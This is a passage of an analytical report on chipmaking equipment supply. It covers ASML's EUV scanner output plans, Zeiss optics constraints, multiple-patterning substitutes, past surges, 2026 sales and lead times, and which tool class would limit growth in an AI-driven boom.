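In the light source, a laser hits each droplet of tin three times. The first two hits spread the droplet into the right shape, and the last is strong enough to make it emit EUV light. The optics are mirrors with many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and a flaw in the layers or the curvature can spoil the image. Two stages move the mask and the wafer in opposite directions, with accelerations that Patel puts at nine times gravity. Each new layer of the chip has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, so each moving part usually has to be accurate to less than one nanometre.

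ASML assembles and tests the scanner in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then rebuilds and retests it there. Patel says this takes many months, so a scanner that leaves the factory in the autumn may not start production until the following year.

The optics look like the hardest module to expand. Patel counts about 18 mirrors per scanner, or nearly 1,200 a year for 65 scanners, which is too few for mass production. The work also needs specialists whom Zeiss can't train quickly. ASML can decide to enlarge Cymer, which it owns, but Zeiss is a separate company.

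ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave an example of this dependence in July 2026, according to the transcript in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He said ASML would stop making the NXE:3600D around the end of the year because the model uses Zeiss optics made only for it, and these would have run out. Chipmakers were still adding 3 nm capacity at the time. This doesn't prove there was a shortage, since Zeiss may have deliberately moved its people to newer optics.

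### How many scanners ASML plans to build

ASML raised its forecasts between April and July 2026. In April, ASML (2026) expected to ship at least 60 low-NA EUV scanners (the standard 0.33 NA kind) that year and at least 80 in 2027. In July, ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about 65, planned 30% more for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. On the July call, Dassen said this meant about 85 scanners in 2027 and about 110 in 2028.

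| Low-NA EUV scanners a year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, March 2026 | about 70 | about 80 | not given |
| ASML, April 2026 | at least 60 | at least 80 | not given |
| ASML, July 2026 | about 65 | about 85 | about 110, under study |
| ASML, October 2026 | about 65 | about 85 | more than 110, under study |

Patel had expected ASML to reach only a little over 100 scanners a year by 2030, even if it expanded very aggressively. ASML now hopes to pass that number in 2028. The 65 scanners for 2026 are over 50% more than it shipped in 2025, according to its October interview in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), so it has just managed a faster increase than the ones it is planning.

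Output of immersion DUV scanners has grown less. ASML expected to ship about 130 in 2026, roughly the same as in 2025. It plans 30% more in 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring annual shipments to about 220.

In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, as Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports. Some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. Three months earlier, Fouquet had told analysts that ASML had the capacity to meet demand, though customers kept revising their forecasts. In October he did not say how large the gap would be, so ASML could be short by a few scanners or by dozens.

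Floor space shouldn't hold ASML back at first. Fouquet said in July that both 30% increases would fit into its existing cleanrooms. Expanding much further would probably require new buildings. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second major campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026. With construction only starting then, the campus is unlikely to add much output before 2028.

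### Planning with one vendor

Some of this planning is easier for ASML because it is the only vendor, so every chipmaker that wants EUV scanners has to tell it how many it needs. An etch vendor sees only its own orders and can't be sure whether a chipmaker has also asked a competitor for the same machines. ASML can also account for new buyers early. Dassen told reporters that the July plan already allowed for Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk is building in Texas, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*.

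Chipmakers also order early because they can't buy EUV scanners from anyone else. ASML (2026) told investors that by July it had orders for nearly all of its 2027 EUV output and many for 2028. Such orders can reassure parts makers that worry about building a plant just before the boom ends. But chipmakers can cancel or postpone them, and ASML lists both among its risks.

ASML can also afford to share its suppliers' risk. It held €7.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, after spending €1.1 billion on its own shares in three months. It took a similar step in 2016, when it agreed to pay €1 billion for a 24.9% stake in Zeiss's chip-optics business and to help fund that business's research and equipment.

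No other supplier can make up for ASML's mistakes. During 2025 it expected much weaker demand for immersion scanners, so it started 2026 with slower production and had to speed up again. Shipments of those scanners stayed flat in a year when chipmakers wanted more of nearly everything. With three strong vendors, one might have forecast demand better.

An accident at a single plant could do more damage. If Zeiss couldn't make mirrors for three months and ASML had none in stock, ASML would lose about 21 of the 85 scanners it plans for 2027, slightly more than the entire planned increase in output from 2026.

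Patel worries most that suppliers are too cautious. In his account, AI companies know how much computing they need, Nvidia plans for a little less, and each supplier further down plans for less again, in some cases half. He thinks these companies doubt the forecasts because they remember earlier busts. If four companies in a row each build for 90% of what their customer asks for, the last one builds for only 66% of the original need (0.9⁴).

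That description no longer fits ASML very well. Dassen said in July that the company was preparing for 110 scanners in 2028 without orders for that many. It may still fit some of ASML's suppliers. Patel says there are more than ten thousand, counting the suppliers' own suppliers, and any of them could delay a scanner by making too few of some part.

As the only EUV scanner maker, ASML has little reason to hold back output, though it could also respond to a shortage by raising prices instead. It finished price talks with its main customers in 2026 and expects to see the full effect from 2028. At those prices, it earns more by shipping more scanners.

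### Scanners in use and how fast they work

Yearly shipments understate how quickly the supply of exposures can grow, because new scanners are faster than old ones.

ASML raised its rating for the NXE:3800E from 220 wafers an hour to 230 in early 2026. The next model, the NXE:3800F, should handle 260. ASML will ship a few in 2027 and more from 2028. According to Dassen, the change of models means that 30% more scanners in 2027 will provide about 45% more wafer capacity. That is plausible, since the increase would be 46% if about a third of the scanners shipped in 2026 are the older NXE:3600D, rated at 160, and ASML ships only NXE:3800Es in 2027.

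The next table adds up the rated hourly output of all the scanners in use. It starts from 275 scanners, the middle of Patel's range of 250 to 300, and assumes that they average 160 wafers an hour and that chipmakers retire none. It also assumes that every scanner shipped in 2028 is an NXE:3800F, which is optimistic.

| End of year | Scanners shipped | Scanners in use | Growth | Combined rating (wafers an hour) | Growth |
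|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | not needed | 275 | not needed | 44,000 | not needed |
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% | 57,400 | 30% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% | 77,000 | 34% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% | 105,600 | 37% |

The number of scanners nearly doubles in three years, while the number of exposures they can make grows 2.4-fold. Scanners in factories have produced far less than their ratings, but the growth rates still hold if the percentage gap stays the same. Finished wafers would grow a bit more slowly than exposures, because each wafer needs more EUV exposures than before. If exposures per wafer rose by 5% in 2027, the 34% growth in exposures would support about 28% more wafers.

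Chipmakers can also buy upgrades from ASML that speed up the scanners they already own. The upgrades need no extra cleanroom space, and ASML (2026) says that many are now mainly software, so installing them takes little machine time. A 5% speed increase across the 340 scanners in use at the end of 2026 would add as much capacity as 17 more scanners of average speed. For comparison, ASML plans to increase shipments by 20 scanners in 2027.

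Customers want these upgrades. In July, ASML expected its service and upgrade sales to grow by over 30% in 2026, and by October it expected about 50%. Those sales include ordinary maintenance, but ASML said upgrades were the main reason its third-quarter sales beat its forecast by €400 million. Upgrades can't make up for missing scanners indefinitely, because a chipmaker can install each one only once.

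Over a longer period, a scanner's speed depends mostly on how much light reaches the wafer. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, about twice the power Patel gives for existing sources, and expects it to allow 330 wafers an hour by 2031. That would be an increase of about 7.5% a year from 230 in 2026.

Better mirrors would also help. Larry Melvin of the software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that the light hits six mirrors, each of which absorbs roughly 40% of it. (Patel's 18 probably includes mirrors elsewhere in the machine.) Only about 4.7% of the light (0.6⁶) remains after all six. If each mirror absorbed 38% instead, about 22% more light would reach the wafer. The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology is working on improved coatings, though nothing suggests they will be ready soon.

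Chipmakers may use some of the extra light for higher doses instead of faster exposures. The same article describes Lam's dry resist as needing less light, which would speed up exposures. A process-tool vendor such as Lam could therefore increase the supply of EUV exposures without ASML building anything.

### Is ASML's supply chain too slow?

Lam expected worldwide spending on wafer fab equipment to grow by nearly 30% in 2027, and Tokyo Electron expected its etcher revenue to grow by more than 25% in the year to March 2027. ASML plans to ship scanners with about 45% more capacity. The comparison isn't exact, because process tools get faster too and some of the growth in their sales comes from higher prices. Still, the fifth premise looks wrong at these growth rates. ASML expects to fall short of demand, but its supply seems to be growing at least as fast as that of process tools.

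To double EUV capacity in 2027, chipmakers would need about 250 new scanners rated at 230 wafers an hour, but ASML plans to ship 85. ASML couldn't close that gap with software or by rearranging its cleanrooms. Zeiss would have to make about three times as many mirrors as the 2027 plan requires. Whether process-tool makers would do any better in that case is a separate question.

### Printing a layer with fewer EUV exposures

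Chipmakers that can't get enough exposures could print some layers differently. The simplest alternative is to split the pattern, printing and etching part of it, recoating the wafer, and then printing and etching the rest. *EUV Requirements Halved* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) points out that each extra exposure repeats the whole cycle of films, resist, etching, cleaning and measurement, which can take dozens of steps.

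Immersion scanners can stand in for an EUV scanner by interleaving exposures, but two exposures aren't always enough. Patel and colleagues put the practical limit of a single EUV exposure at a line spacing of about 32 nanometres, or a half-pitch of 16. The immersion limit is a half-pitch of about 36 nanometres, so two interleaved exposures reach 18 at best, and matching the EUV limit takes at least three.

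The factory can also multiply lines without more exposures. It prints temporary lines, deposits a film over them, and etches away the film except on their sides. It then removes the temporary lines, leaving two thinner lines in place of each one. Doing this twice gives four lines for every one printed. The factory then usually needs further exposures to cut the lines to length.

The simplified counts below assume that each exposure needs one film, one etch into a temporary mask and one measurement, and that every layer ends with one etch into the material underneath. Each doubling of the lines takes two films, three etches and one measurement. The counts exclude resist coating and cleaning. The fourth row is for Sculpta, an Applied Materials machine that stretches a pattern after the scanner prints it.

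| Way to print one layer | EUV exposures | Immersion exposures | Depositions | Etches | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One EUV exposure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Three immersion exposures | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Immersion, lines doubled twice, two cuts | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| One EUV exposure and Sculpta | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3, including Sculpta | 2 |
| Two EUV exposures | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

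Replacing one EUV exposure with immersion exposures therefore adds 2 to 5 depositions, 2 to 7 etches and 2 to 4 measurements. Real factories probably add more. According to ASML's April interview, chipmakers have reported that when a high-NA scanner replaces three EUV exposures with one, the number of steps falls from 100 to 10. That removes two exposures and 88 other steps, far more than the simplified count would give, though many of the 88 are probably coating, baking and cleaning.

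Replacing each EUV exposure with three immersion exposures would put the heaviest new load on ASML's other scanners. ASML plans to raise the speed of its main immersion models to 330 wafers an hour in 2027. At that speed, three exposures take about twice as long as one EUV exposure at 230 wafers an hour, so it takes about two immersion scanners to replace one EUV scanner. The 39 extra immersion scanners that ASML plans for 2027 could replace about 19 EUV scanners if they were all used this way. But chipmakers need them for other layers too, and more exposures also mean more chances for misalignment.

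ASML said in July that DRAM makers were increasingly replacing multiple exposures with single EUV exposures to save money. This increases demand for EUV scanners during a shortage. It may also give DRAM makers an easy way to save EUV exposures, because they could keep some layers on the older process for longer instead of developing a new one.

### Sculpta and high-NA

Sculpta aims an angled ribbon of plasma at the wafer to lengthen holes and trenches in one direction. Applied says it can add 20 nanometres of length for each nanometre of width. A factory can print two trenches with a wide gap between their ends and then stretch them until the gap is narrow. Without Sculpta, a gap that small would need a second exposure.

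Applied estimated in 2023 that the equipment for one extra EUV cycle costs $350 million in a factory that starts 100,000 wafers a month, and that Sculpta could save $250 million of that. With Sculpta, such a factory would also make 1.2 million fewer EUV exposures a year on that layer. That's the work of about two scanners if each processes 75 wafers an hour, as Patel assumes, or two thirds of one scanner at the NXE:3800E's current rating.

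Patel and colleagues thought Applied's Sculpta could eventually reduce demand for EUV by as much as $4.5 billion a year, or about 26 scanners at the $170 million they gave as the price of each. But Applied was promoting a new product, and Patel and colleagues warned that chipmakers can't use it everywhere. Sculpta changes the shape of features without fitting more of them into the same area, so it can't replace a second exposure that adds lines or holes.

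Where Sculpta works, it adds little to the load on other process tools. In the simplified count, it replaces one etch with one shaping pass and saves a deposition. A 2 nm chip could have more than ten layers with double EUV exposures, according to Patel and colleagues. If a wafer needed 25 EUV exposures and Sculpta removed 5 of them, the same scanners could process 25% more wafers.

High-NA scanners reduce the work for process tools even more, but few chipmakers use them in production yet. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel has qualified some layers of its 18A process for both kinds of EUV scanner, with matching yields, and is selling processors made this way. Samsung plans to start volume production with high-NA in 2028 and TSMC around 2030. ASML sold only one high-NA scanner in the second quarter of 2026,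 so these machines won't save many exposures before 2028.

### How much work moves to process tools

Multiple patterning with immersion scanners is the substitute that shifts the most work to etchers. For example, a wafer might need 20 EUV exposures, 50 other exposures and, as before, an illustrative 100 etches. If a chipmaker prints 5 of the EUV layers with three immersion exposures each, the wafer needs 15 EUV exposures, 65 others and 110 etches. The same EUV scanners can then process a third more wafers, but to process them the factory needs 47% more etch capacity and 73% more capacity on its other scanners. With line doubling instead, it needs 80% more etch capacity.

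Few factories could find that much. A more realistic case is one with enough EUV scanners for 100,000 wafers a year and enough etchers for 120,000. It should move layers to immersion only until the etchers are full:

| Method | EUV exposures replaced per wafer, on average | Wafers a year | Extra work for other scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 100,000 | none |
| Three immersion exposures | 2.5 | 114,000 | 31% |
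| Lines doubled twice, two cuts | 1.5 | 108,000 | 18% |

The factory turns 20% of spare etch capacity into 8% to 14% more wafers if it has the immersion scanners to do so. The gain is smaller if each replacement takes more etches than the simplified count includes. If the factory's etchers were already full, moving layers away from EUV would reduce its output, and it would do better to use single EUV exposures wherever it could get them, as the DRAM makers do.

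## Which machines ran short in past surges and in 2026

If several vendors respond to a surge faster than one, sales of process tools should grow faster than sales of scanners, and waits for process tools should lengthen less. Four surges in the chip industry since 2009 offer a test of this, though none came close to the explosive case.

### Growth in three earlier surges

The growth rates below come from the total sales that the five largest toolmakers published. Lam and KLA end their financial years in June, so their rates are calculated from quarterly sales added up to match calendar years. Applied Materials' financial years end in October, and Tokyo Electron's end the following March.

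| Growth in sales | 2009 to 2010 | 2016 to 2018 | 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 182% | 61% | 51% |
| Applied Materials | 90% | 59% | 50% |
| Lam | 151% | 71% | 60% |
| Tokyo Electron | 60% | 60% | 58% |
| KLA | 81% | 32% | 73% |

ASML grew fastest in 2010, when its sales nearly tripled. But sales had collapsed during the financial crisis, and ASML's 2010 sales were only about a fifth above their 2007 level. The toolmakers were mostly restarting idle plants, so 2010 is weak evidence of how quickly they can add new capacity. Applied's 90% growth includes equipment for solar panels and displays, while its chip equipment division grew by about 170%.

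Memory makers drove much of the next boom, and many of them were switching to 3D NAND, which needs a lot of etching and deposition. That probably explains Lam's lead better than any special ability to expand. ASML's sales still grew about as fast as those of Applied and Tokyo Electron, but it had begun selling EUV scanners in volume, at more than €100 million each, so the number of machines it shipped grew less than its sales.

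From 2020 to 2022, ASML's sales grew about as fast as Applied's and somewhat more slowly than Lam's and Tokyo Electron's. But its reported sales understate what it delivered, because ASML skipped some factory testing to get scanners to customers sooner and couldn't count about €3 billion of 2022 shipments as sales until 2023. Counting those shipments in 2022 would raise its two-year growth to a little over 70% at most. Its EUV shipments rose 74%, from 31 scanners in 2020 to 54 in 2022.

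Tokyo Electron charges for most of its exports in yen, so the yen's steep fall in 2022 mainly made its machines cheaper for foreign buyers, rather than inflating its growth as a weak yen normally would for a Japanese exporter.

The prediction about sales therefore fails. Toolmakers with competitors only sometimes outgrew ASML, and the differences seem to have more to do with what chipmakers were building than with how many vendors sold each type of machine.

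### The shortage of 2021 and 2022

Waiting times fit the argument better. Rißka recalls that toolmakers were already warning of waits of up to two years in 2021. Parts were the main problem then too. Manufacturers in many industries couldn't finish products because they lacked tiny chips that hardly anyone had been tracking, and some of them took up to 99 weeks to arrive. ASML, Applied and Lam all told investors that missing parts were delaying their machines. Lam shipped some machines incomplete and installed the missing parts at the customer's factory.

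All five companies were short of parts, but ASML ended the boom with far more unfilled orders relative to annual sales than Applied or KLA. The order and sales figures also come from the companies' accounts.

| Company | Queue at the end of 2022 | Change in sales in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 23 months | +30% |
| KLA | more than 12 months | −8% |
| Applied Materials | 9 months | +3% |
| Tokyo Electron | not given | −17% |
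| Lam | not given | −25% |

Memory makers cut their spending sharply in 2023, and Lam's sales fell by a quarter. ASML's sales rose by nearly a third because it was still delivering machines ordered during the boom. ASML was probably the furthest behind on orders, since it kept growing for a year after its peers began to shrink. This agrees with van Gerven's report that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak.

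Some of the gap has causes other than scarcity. Scanners take longer to build than etchers, so chipmakers order them earlier even in quiet years, and part of ASML's long queue is normal. Lam also depends more on memory makers than ASML does. Chinese chipmakers bought many DUV scanners in 2023, taking some of the delivery slots that other customers had given up. Even so, this is the clearest case in the record of scanners being scarcer than process tools.

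### Sales in the autumn of 2026

*ASML Says Its Customers Want More Machines Than It Can Build* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that ASML's sales reached €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 56% more than the €7.5 billion of a year earlier. Lam's sales rose 54%. Applied's rose 53%, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026).

KLA (2026) slightly beat the midpoint of its own forecast, but it grew only about half as fast as the others, according to EconoTimes' *KLA Revenue Climbs 28.9% as Company Forecasts $4.7 Billion Quarter* (2026). The last column of the table compares the midpoint of each company's forecast for the next quarter with the quarter just ended.

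| Company | Latest quarter | Growth on a year earlier | Forecast change next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | €11.7 billion | 56% | +26% |
| Applied Materials | $10.41 billion | 53% | +7% |
| Lam | $8.22 billion | 54% | +5% |
| KLA | $4.14 billion | 29% | +14% |

ASML usually has a strong fourth quarter, and its sales rose by a similar percentage at the end of 2025, so the 26% rise does not show that it is outgrowing Applied and Lam. The three companies have nearly the same yearly growth. This counts equally against the view that three competing vendors respond faster than a single one and the view that ASML's supply chain is unusually slow.

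Tokyo Electron forecast that its operating profit would grow by nearly 90% over its financial year (Chiang, 2026, *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong*). Profit grows much faster than output in a boom. For example, if a company starts with sales of 100 and profit of 25, and half of every extra unit of sales becomes profit, a 45% rise in sales raises profit by 90%. Those inputs are guesses, but they suggest that Tokyo Electron's sales growth is in the same range as the other companies'.

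### What the growth rates leave out

Applied's sales rose 21% to $34.45 billion over the whole financial year (권, 2026, *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*), but they grew only about 11% in the first nine months. Lam's growth also jumped, from 30% in the June quarter to 54% in the next. Most of the surge in deliveries is therefore recent, and it's too early to tell whether either company can keep growing at more than 50% a year. Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, expected its chip equipment sales to grow by more than 40% over calendar 2026.

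Sales of parts, repairs and upgrades can hide how fast sales of new machines are growing. Lam's total sales rose 30% in the June quarter, but its customer support sales rose 43% and its sales of new machines rose about 24%.

Applied's case is the reverse. 金融界's *应用材料2026财年第四财季营收104.1亿美元、同比增53%，净利润27.2亿美元* (2026) reports that service sales rose 17% while chip equipment sales rose 68%. Morningstar puts equipment growth at 64%, perhaps because it uses a different version of the year-earlier figure. Either way, Applied's deliveries of new machines grew faster than its 53% total revenue growth suggests.

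Applied's adjusted gross margin rose from 48.1% to 50.6% in a year, so its production costs fell from 51.9 to 49.4 cents per dollar of sales. If the cost of each machine and the mix of products had stayed the same, prices would have risen by about 5% (51.9 ÷ 49.4), and Applied's 53% growth in dollar terms would be about 46% growth in the number of machines. If parts also became more expensive, which seems likely, prices rose more and the number of machines grew less.

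ASML has also raised prices, and Ehsan quotes its management as saying it has more flexibility on pricing than in the past. But it sold 113 new systems in the third quarter, up from 86 in the second and 66 a year earlier. The 71% increase over the year is larger than the increase in revenue, so price rises can't account for ASML's growth. The count includes both EUV scanners and much cheaper machines, though, and selling a few dozen more of the cheaper ones would raise it a lot without helping anyone make 3 nm chips.

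Lam's sales rose 26%, from $5.34 billion in the December 2025 quarter to $6.72 billion in the June 2026 quarter. China's share of those sales fell from 35% to 26%, according to Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Lam's sales outside China therefore grew by about 43%, from $3.5 billion to $5.0 billion, while its sales in China shrank slightly.

Lam's finance chief said in July that foreign chipmakers with factories in China were buying more and Chinese chipmakers less, according to StatementDog. Lam has been able to send more of its output to the factories that make AI chips and memory because Chinese customers wanted less of it. ASML can do this with immersion scanners but not with EUV scanners, because export controls have never let it sell those to China. A slump in Chinese demand therefore gives process-tool vendors some spare capacity in the first year of an AI surge, but they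 can use it only once.

### Waits for complete machines in 2026

In July 2026, Korean newspapers reported that waits had grown at all five of the largest toolmakers. According to 俊熹, waits are 1.5 to 2 times as long as normal, so a machine that used to take six months now takes about a year. One Korean toolmaker that supplies TSMC and Micron was quoting waits of 6 to 8 months instead of 3 to 4, and more than a year for some products.

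Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools*, also describes waits up to twice as long as before. The articles came out within two weeks of one another and probably draw on the same Korean reporting, so they aren't independent confirmation.

If having several vendors kept waits down, waits for etchers should have grown less than waits for scanners. The reports give a single range for all five companies, which shows no such difference but is wide enough to hide one, since a six-month wait could have grown to anywhere from nine to twelve months. The reports also don't break waits down by type of machine, and Lam or Tokyo Electron might deliver one kind of etcher on time and another a year late.

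ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that orders for EUV scanners were building up two years ahead, which ASML hadn't seen for many years.

The companies gave different explanations for what was holding them back:

- Lam named cleanroom space and a shortage of some components, according to EconoTimes.
- KLA's executives discussed supply-chain constraints on their July call, as Hsiao (2026), in *KLA executives outline growth strategy amid accelerating AI infrastructure demand*, reports.
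- Dickerson told analysts that AI could grow only as fast as the chip industry expanded, and that Applied was coordinating capacity more closely with both customers and suppliers.
- ASML alone said that its own planned output would fall short, in both 2027 and 2028.

ASML's statement is stronger evidence than the others because companies don't usually like to admit that they are causing a shortage. However, ASML also risks less by admitting it. A chipmaker that heard the same thing from Lam might go to Tokyo Electron, but no one else makes EUV scanners, so ASML's customers can only order earlier and pay more.

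### Orders placed early or twice

A longer wait doesn't always mean that toolmakers have fallen behind. The wait for a new order is roughly:

wait = unfilled orders ÷ machines delivered per month

Suppose a toolmaker delivers 100 machines a month and has 600 on order, so the wait is six months. Its customers then get nervous and start ordering twelve months ahead instead of six. For half a year they place 200 orders a month, and then they go back to 100. The toolmaker now has 1,200 machines on order and a wait of a year. The wait has doubled even though customers want no more machines than before and the toolmaker is delivering them at the same rate.

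A real shortage can take longer than early ordering to double the wait. If customers wanted 130 machines a month and the toolmaker could deliver only 100, the queue would grow by 30 a month and take 20 months to go from 600 to 1,200. Waits doubled quickly in 2026, which is a reason to suspect that early ordering played a part.

According to Chen, in July Samsung and SK hynix were considering ordering earlier. 俊熹 describes how each early order takes up a delivery slot, so other chipmakers face a longer wait and order earlier too.

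Chipmakers can also order twice. One that needs 100 etchers might order 100 from each of two vendors, take whichever arrive first and cancel the rest, so total orders would overstate demand. A chipmaker can do this only where it has already qualified two vendors' machines for the same step, so double ordering should exaggerate shortages of process tools more than shortages of EUV scanners.

*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) compared a chipmaker's repeatedly revised forecasts with its suppliers' deliveries. Suppliers gave worse service when the chipmaker's forecasts for their machines had been unreliable, and the chipmaker sent more inflated forecasts to suppliers that had delivered late. A shortage can start this cycle by delaying deliveries. The chipmaker then inflates its forecasts, which gives toolmakers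 less reason to believe the next ones.

An earlier study, *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003), worked out how one toolmaker weighed its risks by looking at when it began work on machines that customers had forecast but not yet firmly ordered. It behaved as if a cancelled order cost about twice as much as a delay, and as if holding a finished machine cost about three times as much. In the simplest planning model, which ignores cancellations, a company with those last two weights should aim to finish on time only a quarter of the time:

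chance of finishing on time = cost of delay ÷ (cost of delay + cost of holding) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%

The study is more than twenty years old and covers one supplier, but it shows how toolmakers can deliver late in a surge even when they have enough factories and parts. They may have waited for a firm order before starting to build.

Orders in 2026 are probably more reliable than the ones in these studies. Lam's deferred revenue, which it can't yet count as sales, rose by $213 million in three months to $2.43 billion at the end of June, mostly because of down-payments from customers. A chipmaker that has paid a deposit is less likely to order tools it doesn't intend to buy. SK hynix in turn has supply agreements with its main customers that usually last about five years and include deposits.

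### When factories have no room for machines

A shortage of cleanroom space distorts the record in the opposite way, by hiding a shortage of machines. Suppose chipmakers want 120 etchers but have room for only 80, and toolmakers could build 90. Chipmakers order 80 and get them on time. Toolmakers appear to have spare capacity, though they couldn't have built all 120. If new cleanrooms the next year have room for 120 more etchers, and toolmakers can by then build 100, chipmakers will be 20 short.

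Lam has named cleanroom space as a limit for at least a year. The *Earnings call transcript* that Investing.com published for the September quarter of 2025 lists it among the risks. In January 2026, Lam expected the limit to last until new factories opened in 2027 and 2028. It couldn't say how much spending the industry was losing to this limit, because chipmakers were still looking for more space.

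Chipmakers seem to have found more space. Lam's January forecast for spending on wafer fab equipment in 2026, which already allowed for the lack of space, was about $135 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. By October, Lam had raised it to the mid-$150 billions, roughly 15% higher. Price rises account for some of the increase. TSMC, for example, gave higher equipment prices as one reason for raising its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. But chipmakers must also have fitted more machines into existing buildings than Lam had thought possible.

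Waits for machines doubled. If cleanroom space had been the only limit, they should have stayed close to normal, as in the example. Either toolmakers couldn't build machines as fast as chipmakers had room for them, or chipmakers were ordering for cleanrooms that didn't exist yet. Lam's July remarks suggest at least some ordering ahead, since it was taking orders to fill new space as it opened.

Holloway (2026) reports in *Lam Research says chip demand 'fundamentally sold out'* that by September, Lam's finance chief was describing demand as "fundamentally sold out" and capacity as the constraint.

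Toolmakers that looked able to cope in 2026 will face a harder test when the new factories open, because they will have to equip much more floor space at once. TrendForce expects most of the factories now under construction to begin volume production between the second half of 2027 and 2028, according to 俊熹, and the chief executive of SK hynix expects 2027 to be the memory industry's tightest year ever.

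### What the record shows for each class

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for **EUV scanners**. ASML ended the last boom with orders worth nearly two years of sales, and now says it will fall short of demand for two more years. It has still grown as fast as Lam and Applied. Demand for EUV scanners has evidently grown even faster than ASML's output, partly because chipmakers are using more EUV layers and DRAM makers are switching to EUV.

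**Immersion DUV scanners** were also in short supply in 2021 and 2022, so ASML had plenty of warning before its low forecast for 2026 limited the supply of the whole class.

**Etch and deposition tools** became scarce in both recent surges, but vendors could raise deliveries quickly once orders came in. Sales growth varied by process step. Kokusai Electric, which dominates deposition tools that process many wafers at once, increased its sales by 35.5% in the September quarter, according to EconoTimes' *KOKUSAI ELECTRIC Revenue Rises 35.5% on Chip Equipment Sales* (2026). That is well below Lam's 54%. Kokusai also kept its forecast for the year unchanged while Lam was raising its outlook for the market. Kokusai may have already expected this demand or been unable to build more.

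NAND makers haven't yet put the full strain on the supply of etchers, because they have mostly been converting existing lines to taller stacks. Even these conversions more than doubled Lam's NAND sales between the March and June quarters, raising them from 12% to 23% of its new-system sales. In January, Lam expected large investments in new NAND capacity only in 2027 and 2028, when there would be room for it. Those orders would reach etch vendors at about the same time as orders for the new DRAM and logic factories.

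**Metrology and inspection tools** are the hardest class to judge. KLA grew more slowly than the other four from 2016 to 2018, faster than any of them from 2020 to 2022, and is again growing more slowly than ASML, Applied and Lam. In the latest quarters, KLA's sales were 22% of Applied's and Lam's combined sales, down from 26% a year earlier.

Chipmakers may want less inspection per machine now because memory makers, who account for much of the boom, generally inspect less than processor makers. But KLA may also be unable to deliver everything its customers have ordered. Its forecast of 14% growth in one quarter suggests either that its supply is improving or that chipmakers are now buying the inspection tools for etchers they installed earlier. A shortage of inspection tools might not be obvious, since it could show up first as lower yields instead of idle machines.

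## Which class of equipment would bind first

ASML, Applied Materials and Lam grew at nearly the same rate in 2026, yet only ASML said that its own output would fall short. Sales growth therefore can't show which machines would run out first in a bigger surge. The useful measure is how many more wafers each class of machine could handle in a year's time:

growth in wafers a class can support ≈ (deliveries − retirements) ÷ machines in use + growth in average speed − growth in passes per wafer

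The binding class is the one that can support the fewest wafers, counting any spare capacity it started with.

### How fast each class is growing

By the earlier estimate, which starts from about 340 EUV scanners at the end of 2026, the number of exposures that scanners can make will grow by 34% in 2027 and 37% in 2028. If each wafer needs 5% more EUV exposures every year, scanners could support 28% more wafers in 2027 and 31% more in 2028. If chipmakers had retired the 40 oldest scanners and started with 300, ASML's planned deliveries would increase the number of scanners by 28% in 2027 and 29% in 2028, instead of 25% and 26%.

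Nobody publishes how many etchers, deposition tools or inspection tools are on the lines that make advanced chips. Lam's figure of more than 40,000 conductor-etch chambers includes many on old lines, so the inputs for these classes are assumptions.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory, cites a SEMI projection that capacity for chips at 7 nm and below would grow by 14% a year. Wafers were also taking more passes through etchers and deposition tools, so the number of those tools on these lines was probably growing by about 16% a year before the surge. If vendors raised deliveries by 35% in 2026 and raise them by another 25% in 2027, roughly what their forecasts imply after adjusting for price rises, deliveries in 2027 would equal about 20% of the tools in use. KLA's slower growth suggests about 18% for metrology and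 inspection tools.

| Class, in 2027 | Machines added, as a share of those in use | Growth in average speed | Growth in passes per wafer | Growth in wafers it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 25% | 7% | 5% (assumed) | 28% |
| Etch tools | 20% (assumed) | 3% (assumed) | 5% (assumed) | 18% |
| Deposition tools | 20% (assumed) | 3% (assumed) | 5% (assumed) | 18% |
| Metrology and inspection tools | 18% (assumed) | 3% (assumed) | 5% (assumed) | 16% |

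A year's deliveries add proportionally more to the stock of EUV scanners than to the stock of etchers, mainly because most of the scanners are recent. ASML has shipped them for about a decade, but Patel dates mass production to around 2020. Chipmakers have been accumulating etchers for much longer, and DRAM makers in particular added EUV scanners to lines that were already full of other tools.

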